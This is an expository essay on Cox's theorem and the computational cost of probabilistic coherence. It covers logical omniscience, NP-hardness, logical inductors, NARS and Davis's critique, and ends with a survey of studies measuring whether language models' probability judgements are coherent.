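An agent can accept all of Cox's requirements and still fail to meet them, because meeting them takes more computation than it can perform. Most of the difficulty comes from the equivalence requirement, which applies even to equivalences that the agent has had no time to discover.

### Cox's theorem in the AI debates of the 1980s

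In the 1980s, some designers of AI systems used probability to handle uncertainty, while others used fuzzy logic, belief functions or improvised scores such as the "certainty factors" of the medical program MYCIN. Peter Cheeseman defended probability in these debates, and in 1988, according to Halpern, he called Cox's theorem the strongest argument for it. Eric Horvitz, David Heckerman and Curtis Langlotz had already used the theorem in 1986 to compare the competing formalisms. They split the conditions behind Cox's result into separate properties and asked which ones each rival to probability did not satisfy. On such a test, belief functions do not meet the negation requirement, and fuzzy logic does not meet the restriction to propositions that are definitely true or false.

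The method turns a dispute over which formalism is better into questions about single properties. But it compares only the beliefs that each formalism allows an agent to hold, and a designer also needs to know how long a computer will take to work them out.

### A robot that has not drawn the conclusion

Suppose a robot is certain that it is raining and certain that rain makes the ground wet. It hasn't yet put these together, and it gives "the ground is wet" a probability of 0.5. By the product rule,

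p(rain and wet) = p(wet|rain) p(rain) = 1 × 1 = 1.

Wet ground can't be less probable than rain and wet ground together, so p(wet) must also be 1, and the robot has broken the rules.

The robot was certain of the link between rain and wet ground, but it didn't take the step from two certainties to a third. Its beliefs would be coherent if it had instead given the link a probability of 0.5, making p(wet|rain) 0.5, but that would be a different example. Adding the missing step as a further premise ("if both of these are true, the ground is wet") doesn't help, because the robot would then have to apply that premise too. Lewis Carroll illustrated this regress in a comic dialogue in 1895, in which a tortoise grants every premise and never reaches the conclusion.

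The robot's beliefs also expose it to a sure loss. Suppose it uses them as prices, paying £1 for a ticket that returns £1 if it is raining, and charging 50 pence for a ticket that returns £1 if the ground is wet.

| Weather | Rain ticket | Wet-ground ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, wet ground | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| No rain, wet ground | −1 | −0.50 | −1.50 |
| No rain, dry ground | −1 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
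| Rain, dry ground | 0 | +0.50 | +0.50 |

The robot gains only if it rains and the ground stays dry, which its own beliefs rule out. In every other case it loses at least 50 pence.

Ignorance of ordinary facts doesn't expose an agent to a certain loss. If a prize is in one of three boxes and an opponent has looked inside them, he can win money from an agent who gives each box a probability of 1/3. But the same bets would have paid the agent if the prize had been elsewhere, so her loss wasn't certain. De Finetti's argument therefore rules out an agent who has failed to work something out, but not one who doesn't know where the prize is. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that this is implausibly strict, since an opponent needs only one logical fact that the agent has missed.

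The criticism seems fair in the rain example because the missing step is so short, but the requirement is just as strict when millions of steps are missing. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so an agent who is certain of the axioms must be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. Probability theory thus requires *logical omniscience*, or certainty about every logical consequence of what one is certain of. The paper traces recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

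An agent could avoid the demand by treating "the digit is a 7" as a symbol with no connection to arithmetic. Her beliefs would then be coherent whatever probability she gave it, but calculating digits of π would give her no reason to change that probability. To learn from calculation, she has to connect the sentence to arithmetic, and she can then meet Cox's requirements only if she already has the probability that the finished calculation would give.

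This leaves no room for a kind of discovery that scientists value. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's equations couldn't explain. When Einstein found that general relativity accounted for the shift, physicists counted this as strong evidence for his theory. A perfect Bayesian would have gained nothing from the finding, because she would have considered every hypothesis from the start and worked out everything the astronomers' observations implied as soon as they came in. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. It arises because Einstein learned a logical fact, what his theory implied, and the rules of probability describe only agents who already know all such facts.

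### How hard is it to be coherent?

Suppose a school secretary is certain that next year's timetable will meet each of 200 constraints, such as not putting two classes in the laboratory at once. By the product rule, she must also be certain that it will meet all 200 together. If no possible timetable can, her beliefs are incoherent. So to find out whether her beliefs are coherent, she has to find out whether any timetable can meet all the constraints.

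Problems of this kind are *NP-complete*. A proposed timetable is easy to check, but no known method can always quickly find one or show that none exists. If the timetable depends on 100 yes-or-no choices, there are about 10^30 combinations, and a computer that tested a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

Checking coherence is still NP-complete when probabilities can lie between 0 and 1. In *Probabilistic satisfiability* (1988), Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou showed this for the problem of deciding whether any probability function fits a given list of formulas and probabilities. If k stated probabilities are coherent, some distribution over at most k + 1 truth assignments fits them all. A short list of cases is therefore enough to prove that an agent is coherent, but finding that list is hard.

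A designer can avoid the check by using a *Bayesian network*, a method developed by Judea Pearl and others in the 1980s, to build beliefs that are coherent from the start. In general, a probability function on 30 yes-or-no propositions needs 2^30 − 1 numbers, more than a billion. A network links each proposition to the few others on which it directly depends, and stores a small table of probabilities for each. If no proposition depends directly on more than three others, 240 numbers are enough, and multiplying the tables always gives a proper probability function.

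The network then determines the answer to every question, but the agent still has to compute it. Gregory Cooper proved in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Inference Using Bayesian Belief Networks* (1990) that this computation is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as the timetable problem. Three years later, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed that even approximate answers are NP-hard to compute.

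A few coins make it clear why approximation doesn't help. Suppose 100 fair coins settle the choices in the timetable, one coin for each choice. Toss one more coin, the red one, and 200 blue ones. An agent then learns that one of two things happened:

- The red coin landed heads, and the timetable meets every constraint.
- The red coin landed tails, and all 200 blue coins landed heads.

If no timetable meets the constraints, the probability that the red coin landed heads is 0. If at least one does, the probability is almost exactly 1, because the first case has a probability of at least 1/2^101 and the second has a probability of only 1/2^201. An agent who could always estimate such probabilities to within 0.4 could therefore solve every timetable problem. No fast method can do that unless all NP-complete problems have fast solutions, which few computer scientists believe.

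These results concern the worst case, and many practical problems are much easier. When a network is a tree, for example, a computer can find exact answers in time roughly proportional to the network's size. The boiler monitor has only four faults to consider, so it can list all 16 combinations and be logically omniscient about them.

But the boiler monitor also has the best reason to refuse the density requirement. A general reasoner that accepts density could meet it as Halpern suggested, by having beliefs about an unlimited supply of fair coins. The timetable argument requires only fair coins and the words "and", "or" and "not". So an agent that satisfies the theorem in this way can also be asked questions about the coins that it can't answer in any reasonable time. It could restrict itself to simple propositions about the coins, such as those that Halpern's repair uses, but it would then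 be coherent only as long as the questions it was asked stayed simple.

### A market in mathematical sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replace the demand for coherence with one that a computer can meet. They weaken the sure-loss argument, an approach Ian Hacking had tried in 1967. In place of de Finetti's opponent, who knows all of logic, they use computer programs with limited time.

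In a hypothetical market, every mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day an agent sets the prices and has to buy or sell at them, so a price of 50 cents expresses a probability of 0.5. A slow theorem prover keeps adding to a list of sentences it has proved. A trader is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell, and it is *efficiently computable* if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

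A trader's holdings often include sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. To value these holdings, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every assignment of truth values that is consistent, by the rules for "and", "or" and "not", with what the theorem prover has established so far. The trader *exploits* the market if the value of its holdings never falls below some fixed limit under any of these assignments, but rises without limit under some of them as the days pass. An agent meets the *logical induction criterion*, and is called a *logical inductor*, if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market given by its prices. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) puts the same idea in terms of risk: no efficient strategy with finite risk tolerance may earn unbounded profits.

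Suppose an agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day. A trader that buys one share a day risks some money until the theorem prover reaches the sentence. After that, each share is worth a dollar, so the trader gains 50 cents a day for ever. Likewise, the robot in the rain can't keep its price for "the ground is wet" at 0.5 indefinitely, because once "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the ground is wet" are both on the list, every consistent assignment makes "the ground is wet" true.

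A trader can also profit from sentences that the theorem prover will never settle. Suppose "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is, and a trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents. Once "A or B" is on the list, these shares, which cost $5, are worth at least $10 under every remaining assignment. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), which builds on this work, contrasts it with a simpler market that pays out only when someone proves a sentence. Prices in that market would measure provability, and shares of an undecidable sentence and of its negation would both be worthless. Valuing shares by consistent assignments makes one share of each worth a dollar in total, as the sum rule requires.

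### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm for one. It has three parts.

1. A *budgeter* takes a trader and scales down its orders, so that it can never lose more than a fixed budget.
2. A *trading firm* combines the traders. It goes through a list of all efficient traders, adding one more each day, and gives each combination of trader and budget a fixed weight. The weights shrink so quickly down the list that all the losing traders together can never cost the firm more than $2.
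3. A *market maker* looks at the firm's orders for day n and finds prices at which the firm can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences are true.

The firm's total gain therefore stays below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which adds up to $1. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm would make a fixed share of that trader's unlimited profits, minus at most $2. It would then gain more than $1, which is impossible, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

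The market maker must set prices based on traders' orders, which themselves depend on the prices. Consider a sentence stating that its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy. Otherwise it is false and they should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there would be no price at which they did neither. Garrabrant and colleagues require orders to change continuously with prices, so there is always a price in between at which a trader neither buys nor sells. This lets the agent have sensible beliefs about its own beliefs, which Cox's theorem doesn't require.

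The prices come to reflect patterns long before the theorem prover confirms them. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. Each case can be proved only by running the program, which takes longer and longer as n grows. A logical inductor eventually learns to assign a probability close to 1, by day n, to the claim that the program's output for n is 0, 1 or 2, even if that run would finish long after day n. If it persistently set the price too low, a trader could keep buying shares in these claims and profit as the runs finished. Similarly, if the distant digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to a given distant digit being a 7.

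Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 features that earlier writers had wanted in an agent reasoning about logic. They designed the algorithm to have only two of them, being computable and being hard to exploit, and found that ten others followed. This is a reason to think the criterion captures something important about good reasoning. Bayesians give the same kind of reason when they point to how much follows from avoiding a sure loss.

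### Coherent, but only in the limit

A logical inductor's price for each sentence converges over time, and the limiting prices obey the rules of probability. The limit is 1 for provable sentences, 0 for refutable ones, and somewhere in between for undecidable ones. On any day before the limit, the agent can still violate the equivalence requirement by giving "A" and "it is not the case that not-A" different prices. A trader can then buy the cheaper sentence and sell the more expensive one without knowing what A is about.

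Nobody can compute in advance how long the errors will last. Suppose a computable schedule gave the days after which the price of each provable sentence had to stay above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on. We could then decide whether any sentence was provable by waiting for either a proof or a price too low for the schedule. One of these would always happen, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below 1 and so is eventually too low. But no general method can decide provability in arithmetic, so no such schedule can exist.

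The criterion also doesn't constrain an agent's prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one however its prices are changed on finitely many days. An agent could therefore report nonsense for its first billion days and still meet the criterion. The criterion alone doesn't guarantee a user a sensible answer about this afternoon's weather.

Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use", and that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and can't choose which questions to work on. A mathematician who cares about one conjecture can't direct it to focus on that one. They hoped the algorithm would inspire practical methods, as idealised theories of prediction had done in machine learning, but said that whether it would was still to be tested.

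Even with unlimited time, a computable agent cannot approach every ideal of rationality, so it has to choose which to pursue. In 1964 the philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed that an agent should become certain of a true generalisation about numbers as it checks more and more cases. No computable process can approach beliefs that are coherent and also satisfy this condition, so logical inductors do not satisfy it.

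### A system built for insufficient resources

Pei Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) starts from the opposite assumption to Cox's, that an intelligent system normally has incomplete knowledge and finite processing power, and can face new questions at any time. Wang doesn't treat such a system's reasoning as a flawed version of what an unlimited agent would do.

Each judgement in NARS has two numbers. The *frequency* is the proportion of the evidence that is positive, and the *confidence* is w/(w + k), where w is the amount of evidence and k is a constant, usually 1. If three of four trains were late, "trains are late" has frequency 0.75 and confidence 0.8. After 300 late trains out of 400, the frequency is still 0.75, but the confidence is about 0.998.

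In the rain example, NARS has no evidence about wet ground until it draws the inference. If "it is raining" and "rain makes the ground wet" each have frequency 1 and confidence 0.9, the deduction rule gives "the ground is wet" frequency 1 and confidence 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A report of 0.5 from the original robot could mean that it had weighed the evidence and found it balanced, or that it hadn't yet considered the question, whereas NARS distinguishes these cases by their confidence values.

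NARS by design doesn't meet the number requirement, and it doesn't meet the equivalence requirement either. A conclusion's value depends on the evidence and the chain of inferences behind it, so two chains can give the same proposition different values. The system pools the evidence if the chains share none of it, and otherwise keeps the judgement with the higher confidence. It never has to search all its beliefs before it answers, which is the search that makes coherence take so much computation.

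For simple counts of evidence, however, NARS stays close to probability. To act on a judgement, it combines the frequency f and the confidence c into an expectation, c(f − 1/2) + 1/2. For three late trains out of four, this is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.7. If w⁺ is the amount of positive evidence, the formula simplifies to (w⁺ + k/2)/(w + k). A Bayesian who starts with a suitable prior over the proportion of late trains uses the same formula to predict the next train, and with k = 2 it is Laplace's rule of succession. So using two numbers for a judgement is not by itself an objection to probability. NARS departs from probability in how it draws inferences, because it allows inconsistent conclusions in order to answer promptly.

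### Some probabilistic model, or a useful one?

Davis points to another obstacle, besides limited computing power, to using the theorem as a guide to design. In his critique of results like Cox's, he accepts the premises for the sake of argument but thinks a designer would learn very little from the conclusion, because the rules of probability are weak constraints.

Suppose an agent has one hypothesis and six possible pieces of evidence. It can have learned any subset of the six, so there are 64 possible states of evidence. Davis points out that the hypothesis can have any probability between 0 and 1 in each state without breaking the rules. For example, the probability can rise from 0.1 to 0.9 when the agent learns the first piece and fall to 0.2 when it learns the second. The rules forbid some combinations of probabilities, such as giving a conjunction a higher probability than one of its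 parts, but they barely restrict how the agent responds to evidence.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee a model of manageable size. A Bayesian network is small only when many of the propositions are independent of each other, given the ones they directly depend on, and Cox's requirements give no reason to expect such independence.

Davis illustrates this with a hiring test of ten questions and a pass mark of five. Employers hire 90% of those who pass and reject 90% of those who fail. Alice writes a program that predicts a job offer for anyone who scores at least five, and it is right 90% of the time. Bob builds a Bayesian network in which the decision depends directly on all ten answers. It requires 1,024 numbers, one for each pattern of answers, and about a million examples to learn them accurately. Carol adds hidden variables, which reduces the 1,024 numbers to 84, but her model requires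 a more sophisticated learning method. Doug writes down Alice's rule and adds that the decision follows it with probability 0.9. Doug's model is fully probabilistic, but Davis sees essentially no added value in it over Alice's.

That is slightly unfair to Doug, because his 0.9 would be useful to anyone betting on a candidate or planning how many desks to buy. But Alice has measured the same figure and could use it for the same purposes. The useful discovery is that only the total score matters, and neither Alice nor Doug got that discovery from the rules of probability.

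Davis's other example is about choosing between models. An experimenter shows people photographs of male Roman Catholic priests and asks for the probability that all 400,000 priests in the world are male. One sensible prior gives 0.1 to "all are male", 0.1 to "none are", and spreads the rest evenly over the proportions in between. After 11 photographs, the probability that all priests are male has risen to 0.6. Another prior treats each priest's sex as an independent coin toss. The photographs then give no information about the other priests, as with the unlinked coin tosses that Carnap objected to, so the probability stays negligible until almost every priest has been shown.

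The coin-toss prior looks absurd in the first experiment, but it is roughly right if the experimenter asks instead whether all the babies born in Brazil last year were boys. Someone who used the first prior for that question would soon take seriously the possibility that no girls were born there. Both priors satisfy Cox's requirements in both experiments. As Davis notes, a person who swapped the priors would be far more irrational, in the ordinary sense, than one who occasionally judged a conjunction more probable than one of its parts.

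A Bayesian can combine the two models by giving each a weight and using the photographs to update the weights. Davis finds this unsatisfying, because an agent who knows less then needs a more complicated model, containing every possibility that she hasn't ruled out. This is a serious problem for an agent with limited computing power, since it would need more memory to represent what it doesn't know than what it does.

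Almost any pattern of answers can pass as coherent if we can choose the model afterwards. Davis imagines a subject who gives a probability of 0.1 that all priests are male, then 0.9 after seeing one photograph, 0.9 after two and 0.1 after three. Her answers are coherent if she believes that the experimenter would almost certainly show no photographs if some priests were women, and exactly two if all were men. Davis comments that the probabilities in this story explain nothing beyond what was already in the four answers.

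Despite these examples, he calls the practical usefulness of probabilistic models in AI indisputable, but he thinks the theorems add only very moderate support for it and give no reason to stop research on other methods. He also grants that a designer who has a well-founded and workable probabilistic model will generally do better to follow the rules of probability than to manipulate the model's numbers in some other way. If another method does better, that needs explaining, and the most likely explanation is a fault in the model.

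### Is probability the ideal that limited agents approximate?

Defenders of the theorem can reply that probability is the ideal, and that a limited agent should approximate it as closely as its computing power allows. In the same way, the theory of frictionless machines is the right place for engineers to start, even though they don't expect any real machine to be free of friction.

In *Probability Theory Ensues from Assumptions of Approximate Consistency* (2013), Ben Goertzel adapted the proof by Dupré and Tipler and tried to show that an agent which approximately meets their conditions will reason approximately by probability. This is easy to see for a single step. If the agent obeys their rescaling assumption to within 0.01, its probabilities for A and not-A add up to within 0.01 of 1.

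Small errors matter more in longer arguments because they can add up. If an agent multiplies thirty probabilities of 0.9, the result should be about 0.04, but an error of up to 0.01 at each step can produce a total error larger than that. If the agent's figures instead stay close to 1 and the errors all point the same way, the total error over thirty steps can reach almost 0.3. Even if an agent gets each rule nearly right, there may be no single probability function close to all of its beliefs.

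The more serious difficulty is with the word "approximately". Goertzel's argument applies to an agent whose inconsistencies are all small, but limited agents tend to have a few large ones. Missing a single step can cause a large error, as it did for the robot in the rain, which was wrong by 0.5. The example of the red and blue coins shows that no fast method can keep the errors below 0.4 on every question.

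Even so, moving an agent's beliefs closer to the rules of probability is sometimes guaranteed to make them more accurate. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 1 to rain and 0.5 to wet ground, and we measure its error by squared distance from the truth. Wet ground must be at least as probable as rain, so the nearest coherent beliefs are 0.75 for both.

| Probability of rain, of wet ground | Error if rain and wet | Error if no rain but wet | Error if no rain and dry |
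|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5 (the robot) | 0.250 | 1.250 | 1.250 |
| 0.875, 0.625 (halfway) | 0.156 | 0.906 | 1.156 |
| 0.75, 0.75 (nearest coherent) | 0.125 | 0.625 | 1.125 |
| 0.5, 0.5 (also coherent) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The nearest coherent beliefs are more accurate than the robot's in every possible case, and so are the beliefs halfway there. In general, on this measure, every step straight towards the nearest coherent beliefs reduces the error whatever the truth is, so an agent benefits from approximating coherence this way even if it never reaches it. Moving to other coherent beliefs can increase the error. Beliefs of 0.5 and 0.5 are coherent, for example, but if it is raining they are twice as inaccurate as the robot's original ones.

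To find the right direction, the robot has to know that rain makes the ground wet and apply that knowledge, which it had failed to do. In larger problems, finding the nearest coherent beliefs is at least as hard as checking whether one's beliefs are coherent. A robot with one second to spare might also improve its accuracy more by pointing a camera at the ground than by looking for contradictions among its beliefs.

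Supporting the reply properly would require a result about agents with fixed limits on time and memory. It would have to show that the best-performing methods such an agent could run keep its beliefs within a stated distance of a probability function, and that this distance shrinks at a known rate as the limits are raised. Logical induction shows that a computable agent's errors can shrink to zero, but the rate is unknown and there is no comparison with other uses of the same computing time. The hardness results mean that the guarantee couldn't cover every question, so it would have to specify a class of questions that the agent is likely to face. Part of this is already available for tree-shaped networks, where exact answers take little computation.

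Such a result would need a measure of how well an agent performs, and Cox's argument doesn't contain one. In his theorem, a system of beliefs either is isomorphic to probability or isn't. Davis criticises the psychologists Robert Jacobs and John Kruschke for writing in 2011 that probability theory provides an "optimal calculus". He notes that the proofs classify an agent that breaks the rules as irrational but don't show that it does worse than it could.

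## Do existing AI systems reason as the theorem requires?

A language model is a program trained to continue text. At each step, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Researchers have measured in several ways whether the probabilities they get from such models are consistent with one another. To compare their results with Cox's requirements, one first has to decide which of a model's numbers are its plausibilities.

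### Three candidates for a model's plausibility

The next-token probabilities, the most obvious choice, are probabilities of text. They add up to 1 by construction, and multiplying them along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. If a user asks whether it will rain and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, that is the chance that its answer begins with "yes". When another user asks whether it will stay dry, the model calculates the probability of "yes" separately, so the two probabilities need not add up to 1.

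The chance that a model gives an answer can also differ from its confidence in that answer. A model could be sure that a coin is fair and still guess "heads" every time. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) therefore separates a model's beliefs from the distribution of its answers, and points out that estimating one from the other assumes that the two coincide.

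A second candidate is the probability a model states when asked, which most studies use. Researchers usually ask for a single figure, which imposes the theorem's requirement that plausibility be a single number and prevents a model whose evidence supports only a range from reporting that range.

Plausibilities could also come from a model's choices, as in betting arguments. *Revealed Rationality* describes a test by Echenique and Saito that checks whether one set of probabilities and one scale of values could explain all of an agent's investments at various prices. It found no study that had applied such a test to language models. It does cite 2026 work by Yamin and colleagues, who found that models' stated probabilities didn't fully explain their decisions, and by Tak and colleagues, who found that models were averse to unknown probabilities, as many people are with the urn of 90 balls.

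### Another scale or a real violation?

Suppose a model gives 0.7 to A and 0.4 to not-A. These numbers break the sum rule, but raising them to the power 1.17 gives about 0.66 and 0.34, so the model may only be using another scale, like the agent that gave 0.7 to rain and 0.5 to no rain. If the model also gives 0.7 to B and 0.2 to not-B, no change of scale can make its numbers obey the sum rule, because S(0.7) would have to be both 0.4 and 0.2.

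The same problem can arise without two equal numbers. Suppose a model gives 0.8 to A and 0.7 to not-A, but 0.3 to B and 0.2 to not-B. It ranks A above B and also not-A above not-B. In probability, the more plausible of two propositions always has the less plausible negation, so no order-preserving change of scale can turn these numbers into probabilities.

Giving a proposition different numbers under two wordings violates the theorem's requirements on every scale, as does ranking the conjunction of an earthquake and a flood above the flood alone. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, a violation is convincing only if it is larger than this random variation.

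### Statements and their negations

In 2024, Zhu and Griffiths found that the probability judgements of several families of language models were systematically incoherent. Some recent models do much better on the simplest rule, that the probabilities of a proposition and its negation add up to 1. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 about the 2020 US election and found that its answers followed this rule almost perfectly.

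Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, obtained less tidy results from two other systems. Jev, made by the company TypeSafe, answers questions with probabilities instead of text. Qwen3.8-27B is a fairly small language model, which they ran with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. They used 160 items, such as pairs of sentences where the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the three possible labels, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not, and whether one of the other two did. This produced 480 pairs of a statement and its negation:

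| Source of the probabilities | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Both above 0.5 | Both below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 pairs | 1 pair |
| Qwen, next token | 0.293 | 4 pairs | 196 pairs |
| Qwen, stated | 0.122 | 47 pairs | 10 pairs |

Both sets of Qwen's numbers break the negation requirement on every scale, because each set includes pairs with both numbers above 0.5 and pairs with both below 0.5. One pair of each kind is enough to produce the reversal of order described above. An unfamiliar scale might explain why the pairs don't add up to 1, but it can't explain why both kinds occur. The next-token probabilities tend to add up to less than 1, and the stated probabilities to more than 1.

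Jev's reversal depends on a single pair and could be an accident. There is stronger evidence that Jev violates the equivalence requirement. Under the prompt's rules, exactly one of the three labels applies, so "the label is not entailment" means the same as "the label is neutral or contradiction". Jev's probabilities for two such wordings differ by 0.060 on average, about five times the difference between two runs of the same question.

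Jev's separate probabilities for the three labels differed from its answers to the corresponding multiple-choice question by 0.091 on average, which is another failure of equivalence. The separate probabilities add up to 1.14 on average, so Li and colleagues divided each by the total for its item, but the average difference was still 0.096. This isn't the rescaling that Cox's theorem allows, because the divisor changes from item to item.

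Neither system's reported probabilities are close to dense. Jev reports probabilities to two decimal places, and its answers to the yes-or-no questions were never 0 or 1. Qwen's 960 stated answers took only eight values, and 70% of the answers were either 0.95 or 0.05. Qwen's reports are thus about as coarse as those of the doctor with five grades, though its internal calculations may make finer distinctions.

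### Questions that depend on a hidden fact

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models a harder problem. In one item, three sources report on whether a fictional textile plant will close. The model sees how often each has been right in the past, and has to judge whether one of them, the Gazette, is careful or careless. In separate conversations, Potash asked for the probability of closure, the probability that the Gazette is careful, and the probability of closure in each case. The correct values fit together like this:

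0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

The probability that the Gazette is careful is 0.258. The probability of closure is 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure must be 0.307.

On average, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came within two percentage points of their own combined figures. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest average discrepancy, equivalent to about nine points for probabilities near one half. All seven models were nearly consistent when the prompt stated every number and the item was a plain calculation. The discrepancies grew when the models had to interpret words like "usually", and on longer items where a claim depended on several connected statements.

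Potash repeated some questions in three wordings to see which discrepancies persisted. Some persisted in four models, though GPT-6.1 Sol's were small. The persistent errors varied in size and direction from item to item, so no fixed correction would remove them. The large ones are probably real violations rather than the effect of an unfamiliar scale. A change of scale can also produce errors that vary with the numbers involved, but the models' probabilities for a full list of two or three alternatives typically added up to within 0.02 of 1. Many distorted scales keep every pair of alternatives adding up to 1, but only the ordinary scale also does so for every list of three.

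Within each model, the answers that disagreed most with the combined figure had two to five times the error of those that agreed, so disagreement helps to identify unreliable answers. Longer reasoning didn't make a model more consistent. DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900 tokens of reasoning per answer and was less consistent than GPT-6.1 Sol, which used 400. The estimates of persistent error are rough because they come from only 83 cases.

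### Conjunctions and their parts

*OptimismBench* (2026) used 50 items in English to test whether models rate a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never made this error, while Claude Haiku 4.5 made it in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%.

In the election study, GPT-5 did sometimes rate a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts, though never more likely than both, and it made the corresponding error with "or". Imannezhad and colleagues had instructed it to answer as each of 553 people, described by age, gender, education and region. People are prone to these errors, so GPT-5 may have made them because it was imitating people. Its ratings still violate Cox's requirements, but it might give different ones when answering for itself.

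Matta and colleagues cited Cox's theorem as a reason to model beliefs as probabilities, then tested whether a model's confidence obeys the product rule. For each of a set of two-step questions, they sampled 16 answers from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and took the share of the most common answer as its confidence. Its confidence in the whole question differed by 0.257 on average from the product of its confidences in the two steps. In 31% of cases, it was more confident about the whole question than about the second step after being told the correct answer to the first. When the model was asked to state its confidence instead, the figures fell to 0.060 and 4.9%, mainly because it reported near-certainty about almost everything, and the product of two numbers close to 1 is also close to 1.

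The 31% probably overstates the incoherence. Suppose a model is asked to name the mother of a film's director. It wrongly attributes the film to a famous director whose mother's name it has learned, so it answers with confidence 0.9. When it is told that somebody obscure directed the film, its confidence in its best answer falls to 0.3. A perfectly coherent agent could respond the same way, because the correction removed the belief behind its first answer. The test counts this as a violation because it compares the model's confidence in its best answer before and after the correction, even though the two answers can be different propositions.

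### A betting test that needs no outcomes

*Revealed Rationality*, by the economist Isaiah Andrews, turns de Finetti's theorem into a calculation. A researcher asks a model for the probabilities p₁ to pₙ of n events whose logical relations are known. An imaginary opponent then chooses a stake bᵢ for each event, positive for buying a ticket and negative for selling one. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j, and 0 otherwise. The opponent's guaranteed profit is

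L(p) = max over b of [min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The inner part finds the opponent's worst outcome for a given set of stakes, and the outer part finds the stakes that make this worst outcome as good as possible. The limit on the total stake keeps the profit finite. This is a *linear programme*, which computers can solve in time that grows moderately with the number of events and outcomes. However, the number of outcomes can double with each added proposition, so checking coherence this way is still difficult in general.

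*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) shows that L(p) is the smallest adjustment that makes the answers coherent. By de Finetti's theorem, if L(p) is 0, no further test of the same answers can reveal any incoherence. Andrews proposes using L(p) to compare models and as a penalty in training. His *Revealed Rationality* contains no experiments, but in *Dutch Books* he and Suproteem Sarkar questioned 15 models about how the prices of 98 stocks would change.

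In one example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall in price, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other, but the first two add up to 0.7833. An opponent betting at these probabilities could stake a third of a unit on each event, buying the first two bets and selling the third, and gain 0.0111 whatever happens. Raising the first two probabilities by 0.0111 each and lowering the third by 0.0111 would make the answers coherent.

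GPT-OSS-120B's answers guaranteed an opponent an average profit of 0.002 per unit staked, the lowest of the 15 models. The highest was 0.199, for Mistral Small 3.2. Details of the prompt had a large effect. GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when asked all 14 questions about a stock's next day together. A remark from the user that a phone battery was at 70% made it less coherent, and some irrelevant remarks increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Random variation explains little of this, because 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were the same in all five runs.

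Like other betting arguments, the test penalises a model for using an unfamiliar scale, so a model that gave 0.7 to A and 0.4 to not-A would score 0.05. On its own, the stock example could also be a matter of scale, since raising its three numbers to the power 0.94 makes the first two add up to the third. To test Cox's conclusion, a researcher would have to look for a single change of scale that brought L(p) to 0 for all of a model's answers at once. No published study appears to have done this.

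### Do models update by Bayes' rule?

A Bayesian expects her probability after seeing the evidence to equal, on average, her current probability, which is called the *martingale property*. The doctor who starts from a disease rate of 1% expects a positive result with probability 0.158, which would raise her probability to about 6%, and a negative one with probability 0.842, which would lower it to about 0.06%. The weighted average is 1%. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this property to test whether a model's prior belief predicts which way its belief will move, which would be a sign that the model is entrenching its views instead of responding to evidence.

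*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the same idea to generated text by checking whether a model's predictions drift as it reads its own output. It cites 2024 experiments in which Falck and colleagues found that language models violated the property on artificial data. But *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models updated more consistently with Bayes' rule. The models it tested had been trained only to predict text and had not yet been trained as assistants.

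The martingale property also depends on the scale. If the doctor reported the squares of her probabilities, she would fail the test even if she updated perfectly, because she would start at 0.0001 and the average of her possible later reports would be nearly six times as high.

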